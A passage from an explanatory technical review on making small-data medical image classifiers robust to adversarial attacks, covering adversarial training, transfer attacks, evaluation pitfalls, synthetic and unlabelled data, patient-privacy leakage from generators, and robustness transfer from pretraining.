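where $f_\theta(x)$ is the network's list of class probabilities and $x'$ is the altered image. The cross-entropy term CE rewards correct answers on unaltered images. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL measures how far the probabilities move when the attacker steps in, and β sets how much that counts (here 5). The resulting networks had these accuracies, averaged over classes:

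| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack, 4/255) |
|---|---|---|
| Colon tissue (PathMNIST) | 76.08% | 57.45% |
| Children's chest X-rays (PneumoniaMNIST) | 83.68% | 73.85% |
| Retinal scans (OctMNIST) | 72.60% | 59.00% |
| Organs on CT (OrganSMNIST) | 73.71% | 67.88% |
| Breast ultrasound (BreastMNIST) | 74.75% | 64.79% |

The ordinary networks had almost no robust accuracy, so adversarial training on even a few thousand private images can add a good deal of robustness. It lowered clean accuracy by 2 to 12 points, with the largest drop for colon tissue and the next largest for the retinal scans, where it fell from 82.90%. Training for a perturbation budget of 8/255 lowered clean accuracy a little further. On the children's X-rays, the network that had learned only fragile patterns (81.62%) came within about two points of the adversarially trained one. These patterns carry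 real information that ordinary networks use and that a hospital loses by forbidding them.

Mouton and colleagues also tested the networks on images unlike the ones in training, using MedMNIST-C, a version of the test sets with blur, noise, contrast changes and compression. On colon tissue, the ordinary network's accuracy fell to 24.89% and the adversarially trained one's to 45.78%. On retinal scans, which have four classes, the ordinary network scored 27.72%, barely better than guessing, and the adversarially trained one scored 60.90%. Adversarial training gave no advantage on the children's X-rays. A hospital that expects a new scanner may therefore have a reason to want robustness even if it expects no attacker. However, the corruptions were artificial, and simply training on blurred and noisy images might have closed part of the gap.

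The loss of clean accuracy may also depend on how much data there is. *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training* reports almost no loss on large collections of X-rays, measured by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen diseased image a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one (0.5 is chance). The network achieved this with dual batch normalisation, which keeps separate running statistics for original and altered images so that neither distorts the other. A hospital with a few thousand images can use the same method but doesn't have that much data.

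### Does keeping the dataset secret protect the model?

An attacker who cannot see the hospital's model can train a substitute for the same task, alter images to fool it, and send them to the real model. This often works because models that learn the same task tend to draw similar boundaries between classes. When Finlayson and Chung's team attacked their classifiers this way, accuracy fell to 0.01% on retinal photographs, 15.1% on X-rays and 37.9% on images of moles. However, they trained the substitutes on the same images as the targets, and an outsider would not have those images.

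Bortsova and colleagues removed this advantage. They used retinal photographs, chest X-rays from NIH ChestX-ray14 and lymph-node images from PatchCamelyon, and split each training set in half with no patient in both halves. The attacker could not query the target model. The perturbation budget was about 2.5/255, and they averaged the results over two attack methods and two network designs.

For retinal networks trained from scratch, the target's AUC was 0.86 without an attack. It fell to 0.44 when the substitute was trained on the same images as the target, and to 0.56 when the substitute was trained on the other half of the data. When the substitute was trained on only half of that other half, the AUC fell only to 0.75. Keeping the data private therefore gave some protection.

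Pretraining on ImageNet could make a model much easier to attack through a substitute. When the retinal target and the substitute started from the same ImageNet weights and learned from the same images, the target's AUC fell from 0.94 to 0.00, meaning it ranked practically every pair of positive and negative images in the wrong order. When the substitute had a different network design, the AUC fell to 0.24. But when the substitute started from random parameters, the pretrained target kept an AUC of 0.80. Bortsova and colleagues think that pretrained networks keep some of what they learned from ImageNet and so end up with similar decision boundaries. In their data, pretraining increased the transfer of attacks from substitute to target most where it also most improved performance on unaltered images. On lymph-node images, where it did not improve performance at all, pretrained networks were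 harder to attack.

Their last experiment comes closest to a hospital's situation. They trained the target model on a tenth of one half of each dataset, which was about 3,900 retinal photographs or 4,000 X-rays, but 14,900 lymph-node images. The attacker had all of the other half and used the same network design and the same kind of starting parameters as the target.

| Target model | AUC without attack | AUC under attack |
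|---|---|---|
| Retina, pretrained on ImageNet | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| Retina, from scratch | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Chest X-ray, pretrained | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Chest X-ray, from scratch | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Lymph node, pretrained | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Lymph node, from scratch | 0.81 | 0.78 |

The attack barely affected the networks trained from scratch, but the retinal one started at 0.61, not far above guessing, so its score could not fall much. The only good model for retinal photographs was one that outsiders could fool. On X-rays, the pretrained network still did slightly better than guessing after the attack, but it lost more than half of its margin.

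These attackers also had some 40,000 images from the same source as the target's. Where no public data from the same field exist, an outsider would struggle to collect a comparable set, so scarcity hinders the attacker as well as the hospital. It does not hinder an attacker with its own archive, such as an insurer or a hospital chain.

Bortsova and colleagues recommend that developers withhold the network design, the starting weights and the names of any public training data, but be open about how they tested the system. They also suggest avoiding standard parts such as ImageNet weights, but only in addition to real defences and if performance does not suffer much. Judging by their own table, a hospital with 4,000 retinal photographs would lose too much performance without ImageNet weights.

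Keeping the training images private helps even less if the attacker can submit images and read the model's answers. *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports a clean accuracy of 71.3% for an ordinary ResNet-18 trained on 960 retinal photographs for a two-class task. Square Attack, the part of AutoAttack that needs only the model's answers and not its training images, reduced this to 13.3% at a perturbation size of 1/255 and to zero at 4/255. PGD examples made on a different network reduced it to 47.5% and 27.9% at the same sizes.

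Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, tested 3,500 combinations of dataset, model, attack and budget on four medical datasets. Examples made on one vision transformer (a newer type of network that divides the image into patches and relates them to each other) fooled other transformers 91.1% to 93.4% of the time, compared with 72% to 82.4% among older convolutional networks. However, the models were trained on ImageNet and never fine-tuned on medical images, so they would have got most answers wrong without an attack. The study's success rate counts every image a model misclassifies after the change, including those it would have misclassified before. This probably explains why success hardly moved when the budget rose sixteenfold, from 2/255 to 32/255. Curl and colleagues conclude that success rate and size of change are different things. A simpler reading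 is that the models they tested did not work on medical images, so the results are of little use to a hospital judging a model trained for its task.

*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) is more informative, although it studies the detection of fake images. It covers all 3,540 ordered pairs of 60 detectors. Attacks transferred better between detectors that shared a backbone or data used in training or pretraining, which agrees with the medical results. A low success rate from one substitute, or an average over many, could hide a weakness that another substitute exposed. A hospital therefore learns little if it tests its model with a single substitute and sees little damage. If the hospital publishes the weights, an attacker can target the model directly, without a substitute.

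### Mistakes in measuring robustness on medical images

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification*, Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues reviewed 16 publications that had appeared since 2018. Each used only one dataset, and nine tested a single network design. When Ghamizi and colleagues tested seven models on three datasets, their conclusions about robustness clearly differed by dataset, so a published robustness figure for one collection of X-rays is a weak guide to robustness on another hospital's.

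Nine of the 16 also reduced the task to two classes, although a chest X-ray can show several diseases at once. With several labels, it is not obvious what counts as fooling the model. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (Pal, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) counts an attack as successful only if the classifier misses every disease present, regardless of its other predictions. Under a looser rule, one changed label would be enough. Ghamizi and colleagues propose k-robust accuracy, which compares the k most probable true labels with the k labels that the model ranks highest under attack. This metric gives partial credit and also works for labels on which radiologists disagree.

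Models can also look more robust when tested on only two classes. On pictures of skin lesions, Dong and colleagues' ordinary network kept 36.9% accuracy under AutoAttack at 1/255 with two classes but only 8.5% with three. Under attacks through a substitute, accuracy was instead lower with two classes, perhaps because boundaries between several classes differ more from one network to the next. The hospital's "pneumonia or normal" classifier has only two classes, so its robust accuracy would not carry over to a version that also looks for other findings.

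Class imbalance distorts accuracy. When Finlayson and Chung's team pasted ordinary image patches onto chest X-rays as a control, accuracy only dropped from 94.9% to 92.1%, while the AUC dropped from 0.937 to 0.539. The model could barely tell sick patients from healthy ones, but its accuracy stayed high because most test images were healthy and it still classified them as healthy.

Robust accuracy needs the same caution, because a model that gives every image the same answer is immune to attack. In any two-class test, always choosing the more common class scores at least 50%, with or without an attacker. One of the adversarially trained retinal networks in Dong and colleagues' benchmark had 55.0% clean accuracy and 49.2% under AutoAttack at 8/255. Its accuracy fell by only 5.8 points, but it had learned very little. AUC can mislead in the same way. On 14 chest findings, an adversarially trained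 network had an AUC of 71.4% without an attack and 53.1% under PGD at 4/255. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%, so the network was only slightly better than chance under attack, even though it kept about three quarters of its original AUC. Mouton and colleagues report accuracy averaged over classes, which at least makes the guessing rate clear.

Weak attacks are also common. Fourteen of the 16 publications used potentially strong methods, but with few steps and small budgets, and only two tested strong defences. Stronger attacks can lower accuracy much further. Dong and colleagues' benchmark tested one defence on retinal photographs with four classes and a budget of 8/255. Its accuracy was 13.3% under a single-step attack, 11.3% under 20 steps of PGD and 1.7% under AutoAttack.

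Low-resolution images reduce the compute an experiment needs, but they make its results hard to transfer to clinical use. At 32×32 pixels, a faint lung shadow may be lost even without an attack. Bortsova and colleagues used retinal photographs at 512×512, which is closer to clinical use. Robust accuracies measured at such different image sizes are not comparable, even at the same perturbation budget.

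Budgets borrowed from photographs may also be too large for some medical images. Bortsova and colleagues compared altered images side by side with the originals and found that a change of about 2.5/255 was subtle but visible on X-rays, and almost invisible on retinal photographs and tissue images. A budget of 4/255 on an X-ray may therefore allow changes that a radiologist would spot. Bortsova's team advises choosing the budget separately for each type of image, ideally through a blinded study in which medical experts look for the alterations, though they did not run one.

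A budget can also be too narrow to cover some attacks. Pal and colleagues used an image generator to redraw each X-ray, adjusting the generator's text input until the classifier failed. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, the classifiers' AUC fell to between 0.39 and 0.56, while clinicians read 95.9% of the altered images the same way as before. With many diseases at once, the share was 73.8%, so in about a quarter of those cases the alteration may have changed the image's medical meaning. This method does not keep pixels within four grey levels of their original values, so robust accuracy measured at 4/255 gives no assurance against it.

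## Why does robust training need extra data, and where can it come from?

A network can learn to resist attacks on its training images and still be fooled by attacks on new ones. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs. Under attack, the network classified nearly all the training photographs correctly but only 47% of the test photographs. Its clean accuracy, meaning its accuracy without an attack, was about 87% on the test photographs, so mainly its robustness failed to carry over. They suspected that 50,000 images were too few. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, clean accuracy stopped improving with far fewer training images than robust accuracy did. A hospital with 4,708 X-rays has less than a tenth as many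 images as CIFAR-10's training set.

### The Gaussian model

Schmidt and colleagues explained the gap with a model simple enough to calculate by hand. An image consists of $d$ numbers, one per pixel (three per pixel in colour). Its label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, say pneumonia or normal. The average pneumonia image is $\theta$, the average normal image is $-\theta$, and each actual image is its class average plus independent noise:

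$$x = y\,\theta + \sigma z, \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I_d), \qquad \|\theta\|_2 = \sqrt{d}.$$

The last condition means that the entries of $\theta$ typically have magnitude about 1. The noise level $\sigma$ may be as large as a constant times $d^{1/4}$, so a single pixel carries almost no information about the class.

A 224×224 greyscale scan has $d = 50{,}176$ pixels. Suppose every entry of $\theta$ is +1 or −1, $\sigma = 7.5$, and the hospital has one labelled scan. It uses that scan as the weights of a linear classifier, flipping all the signs if the label is "normal". To classify a new scan, it multiplies each pixel by the matching weight and adds up the results. Each pixel contributes 1 on average in the correct direction, so the total is about 50,176, with a standard deviation of about 12,600 from the noise. The average score is therefore about four standard deviations on the correct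 side of zero, so one example is enough for almost perfect clean accuracy.

Suppose an attacker can shift every pixel by up to $r = 0.25$, a quarter of the typical class signal. The weights are mostly noise copied from the one training scan, and their average size is about 6. Pushing each pixel against the sign of its weight lowers the score by $0.25 \times 6 \times 50{,}176 \approx 75{,}000$, which is more than the whole signal, so the classifier gets about 98% of scans wrong. If the weights are instead the average of five labelled scans, much of the noise cancels and their average size shrinks to about 2.8. The same attack then lowers the score by only about 35,000, and robust error drops below 1%.

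These counts are tiny because the problem is easy. The growth rate matters more. Schmidt and colleagues proved that, for budgets that are not extremely small, the number of labelled images $n$ needed for robust accuracy satisfies

$$\frac{c}{\log d} \;\le\; \frac{n}{r^2\sqrt{d}} \;\le\; C$$

for some constants $c$ and $C$, while one image remains enough for clean accuracy at any size. For a 32×32 colour image, $d$ is 3,072 and $\sqrt{d}$ is about 55. For the 224×224 scan, $\sqrt{d}$ is exactly 224. At the same perturbation budget, the scan therefore needs about four times as many images.

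The lower limit applies to every learning method. After training on $n$ images, a learner has only an imprecise estimate of $\theta$. If every entry of that estimate is smaller than the budget, the attacker can subtract the estimate from pneumonia images and add it to normal ones. The learner then cannot distinguish the two classes and can do no better than guess. More images improve the estimate until the attacker can no longer cancel it within the budget.

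Unlike the pixels in this model, neighbouring pixels in real scans resemble each other, so doubling the resolution of an X-ray quadruples $d$ without providing four times as much independent evidence. The lecture notes *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) mention evidence that real data lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels, although analyses that start from this also suggest that robust training needs a lot of data. The amount of extra data needed also depends on the kind of image. Schmidt and colleagues analysed a second model in which every pixel is either +1 or −1. In that model, rounding each pixel to the nearer value undoes any attack with a budget below 1, and one example is again enough. Rounding did reduce the need for data on handwritten digits, which are nearly black and white, but it made no significant difference on the photographs in CIFAR-10. X-rays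 are full of intermediate greys, so they probably resemble the photographs more than the digits in this respect.

The model gives a reason to expect a gap, then, but cannot tell a hospital how many X-rays it needs.

### Labelling extra images with an ordinary classifier

Labels turn out to be the less important part of the extra data. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, used the cheap success of ordinary training to get robust training started. Their method, robust self-training, has three steps:

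1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled images.
2. Let it label a large number of unlabelled images.
3. Train a new network adversarially on both sets together.

They proved that this closes the gap in the Gaussian model. Even if the ordinary classifier mislabels a third of the images, the average of many images labeled this way still points along $\theta$, because most of the labels are correct and the noise cancels as the number of images grows. Their proof requires 72 times as many images as the version with true labels, but that factor does not grow with image size, and the method needs only as many true labels as ordinary training does.

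A model trained on CIFAR-10's 50,000 labelled photographs and 500,000 extra unlabelled ones reached 62.5% robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 8/255, compared with 55.4% for the best earlier model trained on CIFAR-10 alone. Clean accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.7%. The robust accuracy figures come from tuned PGD attacks. AutoAttack later reduced the new model's robust accuracy to 59.53%, which is still a clear gain. Adversarial training is essential, because ordinary training with the same extra images gave 96.4% clean accuracy and zero robust accuracy.

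SVHN's 531,000 extra images are labeled, so they can be used to test directly how much the labels matter. Robust accuracy at 4/255 was 75.3% with only the 73,000 core images. Adding the extra images raised it to 86.0% with machine-made labels and 86.4% with the true labels.

But the extra CIFAR-10 photographs came from 80 Million Tiny Images, the larger collection from which CIFAR-10 was taken and labelled by hand. Carmon and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise the ten CIFAR-10 classes and kept the 50,000 best matches for each, so the extra photographs were much like CIFAR-10 itself rather than a random sample of the web. Nobody can do this for a type of scan with no public data.

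A hospital's closest substitute for public data may be its own archive. If it holds 50,000 children's X-rays and a radiologist has labelled only 4,708, the rest are well suited to self-training. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, training on 8,000 labelled images and the 500,000 unlabelled ones beat adversarial training on all 50,000 labelled images. But the hospital's unlabelled X-rays are also private, so it needs a legal basis for using them, and they add more patients whose data the model might reveal.

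### Unlabelled images from another field

A hospital without such an archive might try unlabelled images of something else. Carmon and colleagues considered the simplest case, in which part of the extra data is noise that carries no information about the classes. If only half of the images are relevant, training in the Gaussian model requires twice as many relevant images, and therefore four times as many in total. In their experiments, extra data that was 50% relevant still gave noticeable gains.

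Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Unlabeled Out-of-Domain Data*, studied images that do fall into two classes, but shifted ones. Let $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ be the average images of the hospital's two classes and $\tilde\mu_1$ and $\tilde\mu_2$ those of the outside source. They measure the shift as

$$s = \max_{i=1,2} \frac{\|\tilde\mu_i - \mu_i\|}{\|\tilde\mu_1 - \tilde\mu_2\|},$$

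the distance that a class has moved, relative to the distance between the classes. If $s$ is small enough (at most 1/4), then about $r^2\sqrt{d}\,\log d$ unlabelled images bring the robust error down to 1%, nearly the same number as from the right field. If $s$ is 1/2 or more, the worst case is a robust error of at least 49%, so self-training can produce a model no better than a coin toss. At that distance, the two outside classes may differ along a direction that has nothing to do with the diagnosis, and the second model learns that direction.

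Images from another field can even work better than images from the hospital's own. Deng and colleagues constructed a case in which the outside classes lie closer together than the hospital's. Robust error was no higher than with the same number of images from the hospital's own field, and in simulations it was lower. They explain this as a kind of regularisation, a pressure towards simpler classifiers. Images from a very different field may also help if the same pixels or features matter in both fields, even with different weights. The unlabelled images can then be used to identify which features to keep, and the number of labelled images needed grows with the square root of the number of useful features instead of the square root of the total. If 2,500 of the 50,176 pixels in a scan are useful, the square root falls from 224 to 50.

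Their experiments used a fairly small shift. They collected 500,000 pictures in a few hours by searching Bing Images for keywords for the CIFAR-10 classes. An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier's predictions matched the keywords for 68% of them. Adding the pictures to the training data raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD from 55.4% to 58.8%, a smaller gain than with the photographs selected from 80 Million Tiny Images. On SVHN, they added random noise to the extra images, and the gain shrank as the noise increased.

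All these pictures show the same ten kinds of object as CIFAR-10. The medical counterpart would be X-rays from a hospital with older machines. Photographs are a much worse fit, because a pneumonia classifier has to label a picture of a dog "pneumonia" or "normal", and neither label applies. They are more useful for pretraining, where the network does not have to sort them into the hospital's classes.

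In *Out-of-Domain Unlabeled Data Improves Generalization*, Saberi, Najafi and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier to tell tumours from normal colon tissue, using unlabelled lymph-node images from PatchCamelyon as extra data. With 50 labelled colon images, adding 3,000 lymph-node images raised clean accuracy from 82% to 87%. With 300 labelled images, adding 8,000 lymph-node images raised it from 87% to 90%, compared with 94% for 32,000 labelled colon images. The method builds on ideas from robust training, and Saberi and colleagues prove a bound for the robust case, but the experiment did not test the classifier under attack. Stained colon and lymph-node tissue also look far more alike than X-rays and everyday photographs do, so data from a more distant field may help less.

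### Images from a generator trained on the private data

The easiest way to get extra images is to alter copies of the existing ones. Carmon and colleagues tried two popular recipes for cropping, recolouring and masking photographs, and found that they improved clean accuracy but gave essentially no extra robustness. The result may differ for medical images. In *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (2025), Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues combined such alterations with adversarial training on mammograms, X-rays and ultrasound, and report better robustness than with six alternatives, including either technique alone.

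A more ambitious option is to train an image generator on the private images and use it to produce new ones. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, did this with generators trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set. They labelled the generated images with an ordinary classifier, then adversarially trained a second network on the real and generated images, as in robust self-training. The best generator was a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into an image by removing the noise in many small steps. Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, reached similar results independently. Both teams included AutoAttack in their tests.

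| Dataset | Study | Perturbation budget | Robust accuracy, real images only | Robust accuracy with generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Gowal and colleagues | 8/255 | 57.14% | 66.10% |
| CIFAR-10 | Sehwag and colleagues | 8/255 | 53.1% | 60.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | Gowal and colleagues | 8/255 | 30.03% | 33.49% |
| SVHN | Gowal and colleagues | 8/255 | 56.83% | 60.90% |
| CelebA (faces) | Sehwag and colleagues | 8/255 | 60.2% | 63.4% |
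| ImageNet, 64×64 | Sehwag and colleagues | 2/255 | 28.1% | 28.4% |
| ImageNet | Gowal and colleagues | 4/255 | 44.44% | 45.30% |

Reaching 66.10% took 100 million generated images, and was slightly better than the 65.87% that the best earlier model reached with extra real photographs. On ImageNet, there was almost no gain.

Generated images help by making better use of the 50,000 photographs the generator was trained on, since the generator can't contain facts about the world that those photographs lack. A large network trained adversarially gives stable answers around each training image but can do almost anything between them. Generated images fill some of that space, and the ordinary classifier, which generalises well (95.68% clean accuracy here), can label them correctly. Training on these labelled images passes what the classifier has learned about new images to the robust network.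 According to Gowal and colleagues, this requires an accurate ordinary classifier and a generator that rarely produces adversarial examples by accident and can produce every kind of realistic image.

These conditions do not have to hold perfectly. Using an ordinary classifier with only 74.47% clean accuracy raised the robust accuracy of a mid-sized network from 54.44% to 58.15%. Even extremely blurry pictures drawn from a Gaussian distribution fitted to each class added 0.93 percentage points. Pictures that stay too close to the originals are less useful. When Gowal and colleagues blended pairs of training photographs, 90% of the blends were closer to a training photograph than to a test photograph or another blend. Pictures from the diffusion model were equally likely to be closest to a training photograph or a test photograph, at about 29% each.

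Sehwag and colleagues put a limit on how much robustness can be lost between generated and real images. For a classifier $h$, let $\mathrm{Rob}(h, D)$ be the average distance from an image in $D$ to the nearest altered version that $h$ gets wrong. If $D$ is the real data and $\tilde D$ the generated data, with the classes equally common in both, then

$$\left|\mathrm{Rob}(h, \tilde D) - \mathrm{Rob}(h, D)\right| \le W(D, \tilde D),$$

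where $W$ is the average distance by which one would have to move the generated images of each class to turn them into the real ones. If a model withstands changes of size 3 on average on generated scans and $W$ is 1, it withstands changes of at least 2 on average on real scans.

$W$ is hard to compute, but adversarially training a second network to tell real images from generated ones gives an estimate. The smaller the perturbation budget at which this network fails, the closer the two sets are. This test correctly ranked seven generators by the robustness of networks trained on their images. FID, the usual measure of image quality, ranked StyleGAN first, but a network trained only on a million StyleGAN images had 45.0% robust accuracy, compared with 53.1% for one trained on the diffusion model's images and 48.7% for one trained on the 50,000 real photographs. A hospital could run the same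 test on its own scans before spending weeks on robust training.

The gains are much less certain to carry over to a small medical dataset. The CIFAR-10 generator had 5,000 training images per class, more than the children's X-ray set has in total. The closest medical test is *TSynD* (Niemeijer, Ehrhardt and colleagues, 2024), which used MedMNIST datasets with only 1% or 10% of the labelled images. Its generator is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds it. At each training step, the method adjusts the code of a real image to make the classifier as uncertain as possible about the rebuilt image, then trains the classifier on that rebuilt image with the original label. With 10% of the labels, accuracy under attack rose from 21.1% to 47.8% on colon tissue and from 3.3% to 42.8% on retinal scans.

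These results have serious limitations. The attack was a single step along the sign of the gradient, which is a weak test. Niemeijer and colleagues did not use adversarial training. They also trained the autoencoder on the full training set without labels, so it had seen the other 90% or 99% of the images. The experiment is therefore closer to self-training with the hospital's own archive than to building a generator from a few hundred scans.

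Generated scans seem good enough for ordinary training in some cases. *Diagnostically Meaningful, Privacy-aware Synthetic Chest CT via Class-Conditional Latent Sampling* (2026) describes a generator that produces chest CT scans with and without pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. Classifiers trained on its images were accurate on real scans, but they fell further behind classifiers trained on real images when tested on a second collection that was not used to train the generator.

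### What a generator reveals about patients

A generator trained on a few thousand scans may memorize them. In *Frequency-Calibrated Membership Inference Attacks on Medical Image Diffusion Models*, Zhao, Tokuoka and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion model on about 3,600 chest X-rays and tried to tell these apart from 3,600 others. Their attack adds noise to an X-ray, has the model remove it, and compares the result with the original, because a diffusion model restores images from its training set more faithfully than other images. To avoid mistaking simple images for memorized ones, they compared only the parts with a medium amount of detail.

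The attack gave a training X-ray a higher score than an outside one 97.1% of the time. With the threshold set so that it wrongly flagged 1% of the outside X-rays, it identified 40.9% of the training X-rays, or about 1,470, with 36 false alarms. On brain MRI, the figures were 92.6% and 32.8%, but the outside scans came from a different institution, so differences between scanners may explain part of the attack's success. The attacker needs the generator itself and a copy of the patient's scan. The model had processed each X-ray more than 5,000 times in training, and a shorter run would probably have leaked less.

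A generator can also copy a patient's scan. Scardace, Guarnera and colleagues (2026) review the evidence in *Auditing Patient Privacy in Medical Generative Models*. In one 2026 study they cite, which covered several kinds of medical image, generators had memorised over 37% of patient records, and nearly 70% of the generated samples were copies of a patient's data. Memorisation is worse with small datasets, duplicate images, long training and models that generate images for a requested class, and it affects rare classes more than common ones. Other types of generator also copy, but their lower image quality makes the copies harder to recognise.

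A copied X-ray exposes a patient and adds nothing to robust training that the original did not. The hospital could search for near-copies and delete them. Scardace and colleagues designed a similarity measure for this search, and on brain MRI it found copies more reliably than earlier measures, even when the copies were shifted or distorted. Deleting copies makes the generated images safer to share but doesn't remove what the generator has memorized. A hospital that needs the images only for training can keep both the images and the generator private, so that outsiders can learn about patients only through the finished classifier.

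### Generators trained with differential privacy

If the hospital trains the generator with differential privacy, for example using DP-SGD, it can reuse the images as often as it likes without weakening the privacy guarantee. Let $M$ be the private training and sampling procedure, and let $f$ be anything the hospital does with the images afterwards without going back to the scans. If $M$ is (ε, δ)-differentially private, then $M$ followed by $f$ is too, with the same ε and δ, because the outcome of $f$ depends on the patients only through the images, and the guarantee already covers every possible set of images. The hospital can therefore run ten attack steps on each image, try fifty training settings, send the images to another clinic and keep them after deleting the scans, without using any more of the privacy budget than $M$ did.

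The generator's formal privacy guarantee no longer covers the final model if robust training also uses the real scans without privacy protection. Gowal and colleagues and Sehwag and colleagues both got their best results by mixing real and generated images in every batch, and Gowal and colleagues labelled their generated images with a classifier trained on real ones. To keep a formal guarantee, a hospital has to leave the real scans out of robust training or use more of the privacy budget to train on them. The labels must also come from the private generator or from a classifier that was itself trained privately.

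Private generators also produce worse images. *DPImageBench* (2025) compares these generators by training ordinary classifiers on their output and testing the classifiers on the real, sensitive images. For one diffusion method that builds on a public pretrained model, accuracy across seven datasets ranged from 7.4% to 84.6% at a privacy budget of 1, and from 20.3% to 95.0% at a budget of 10. On one dataset, the larger budget raised accuracy from 55.1% to 72.6%. Even these accuracies are inflated, because they are for the classifier that did best on the sensitive test images, and a hospital that picked its classifier this way would be using private data again.

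Generating good synthetic images privately usually requires public images of a similar kind. *Private Training & Data Generation by Clustering Embeddings* (2025) describes a method that privately summarises image embeddings, then turns new embeddings into images with a pretrained decoder. The method works well at small privacy budgets when the decoder was trained on data similar to the private set, but a hospital without public data from its own field would not have such a decoder.

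*FedDP-PALD* (2026) describes a diffusion model that generates compressed codes of medical images at a moderate privacy budget of 4. A classifier trained on the generated codes had an AUC of 0.88 on real data, about 0.07 lower than one trained on the codes of real images. It found every positive case but also flagged about 37% of the negative ones. Its AUC had a standard deviation of 0.07 over three runs, so the size of the loss is uncertain. All these figures are for unaltered images. The loss could be larger under attack, because Sehwag and colleagues' bound allows more robustness to be lost when the generated images are further from the real ones.

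## How much robustness carries over from models trained on everyday images?

A hospital that cannot find extra scans can use a network already trained adversarially on photographs. The approach that takes the least computation is linear probing, which keeps the pretrained layers fixed and trains only a new final layer on their outputs, called features. ResNet-50 has about 23.5 million parameters in its fixed layers and produces 2,048 features per image, so a final layer for two classes has just 4,098 parameters. A few thousand X-rays can be enough to train that layer, and the hospital does not have to attack its own scans during training.

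### Why robustness can carry over

Let $\phi(x)$ be the features of image $x$. The final layer gives each class $k$ a score $g_k(x) = w_k^\top \phi(x) + b_k$, where $w_k$ is a list of weights and $b_k$ is a constant. An attacker who alters the image can change the scores only by changing the features. Let $\kappa$ be the furthest the attacker can move them within the perturbation budget, measured as a straight-line distance. If $c$ is the correct class and $j$ is a rival, then

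$$g_c(x') - g_j(x') \;\ge\; g_c(x) - g_j(x) \;-\; \kappa\,\|w_c - w_j\|_2 .$$

The gap between the two scores changes by the dot product of the weight difference and the change in the features, which by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality is at most the product of the two vectors' lengths.

Suppose the model gives an X-ray a pneumonia score 1.2 higher than its score for "normal", the norm of the weight difference is 2, and $\kappa$ is 0.5. The attack can then shrink the gap by at most 2 × 0.5 = 1.0. At least 0.2 remains, so no attack within the budget can change the answer from "pneumonia". The guarantee holds as long as $\kappa$ is below 1.2 / 2 = 0.6. Shrinking the weights doesn't help, because halving them halves both the gap and the norm, so the limit on $\kappa$ is still 0.6.

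*On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks* (Nern, Georgi and colleagues, 2022) proved this condition and checked it on real networks. Every image that met the condition kept its class under attack. Many images that failed it also kept their class, because the bound assumes that the features move in the most harmful direction, and they often do not. A hospital can therefore rely on the bound when an image meets the condition, but failing it is only weak evidence that an attack would succeed.

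### Why the guarantee may fail on scans

Adversarial pretraining keeps $\kappa$ small for the images it uses, but this does not guarantee that $\kappa$ is small for other images. An X-ray may activate features that photographs rarely activated, and pretraining may have done little to stabilize those features.

Nern and colleagues took a network adversarially trained on ImageNet, attacked its features directly, and measured how far the features moved, averaging over each of three new datasets. They also trained a final layer for each dataset and measured how much an attack raised the loss.

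| New images | Average feature movement | Rise in loss under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Intel Image (landscapes and buildings) | 2.75 | 0.14 |
| CIFAR-10 (small everyday photographs) | 15.7 | 4.14 |
| Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothes) | 53.2 | 9.4 |

The same network's features moved almost 20 times as far on the clothes as on the landscapes. When the loss rises by 0.14, the probability the model gives to the correct class typically falls by about 13%. When it rises by 4.14, that probability typically falls to about a sixtieth of its original value. On CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, almost no test image met the condition for guaranteed robustness. If $\kappa$ in the pneumonia example grew by the same factor of almost 20, from 0.5 to nearly 10, a gap of 1.2 would guarantee nothing.

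Nern and colleagues suspect that the large difference between ImageNet and these low-resolution images is the cause. A network adversarially trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, had much steadier features on all three datasets, with movements between 0.98 and 2.11. The two networks' features have different scales, so only comparisons within one network mean much. None of the datasets is medical, so the figures show that $\kappa$ can grow a great deal on unfamiliar images but not how much it grows on X-rays.

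A hospital can measure this itself without any labels, by running PGD on its own scans to push the features as far as possible from their original values. The result is only a lower estimate of $\kappa$, since a stronger attack might push the features further. A large value is therefore a clear warning, but a small one, though encouraging, does not prove that $\kappa$ is small.

### Experiments with a new final layer

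Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning*, showed that the robustness of an adversarially trained network comes mostly from its early and middle layers. They retrained the network's last layers on unaltered images and kept the rest fixed. Robust accuracy did not fall when they retrained only the last one or two blocks, but it dropped suddenly when they retrained more.

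They then moved networks to new tasks by training a new final layer on unaltered images, and measured robust accuracy with 20-step PGD.

| Source data | New task | Budget | Clean accuracy, ordinary pretraining | Clean accuracy, robust pretraining | Robust accuracy, robust pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 83.05% | 72.05% | 17.70% |
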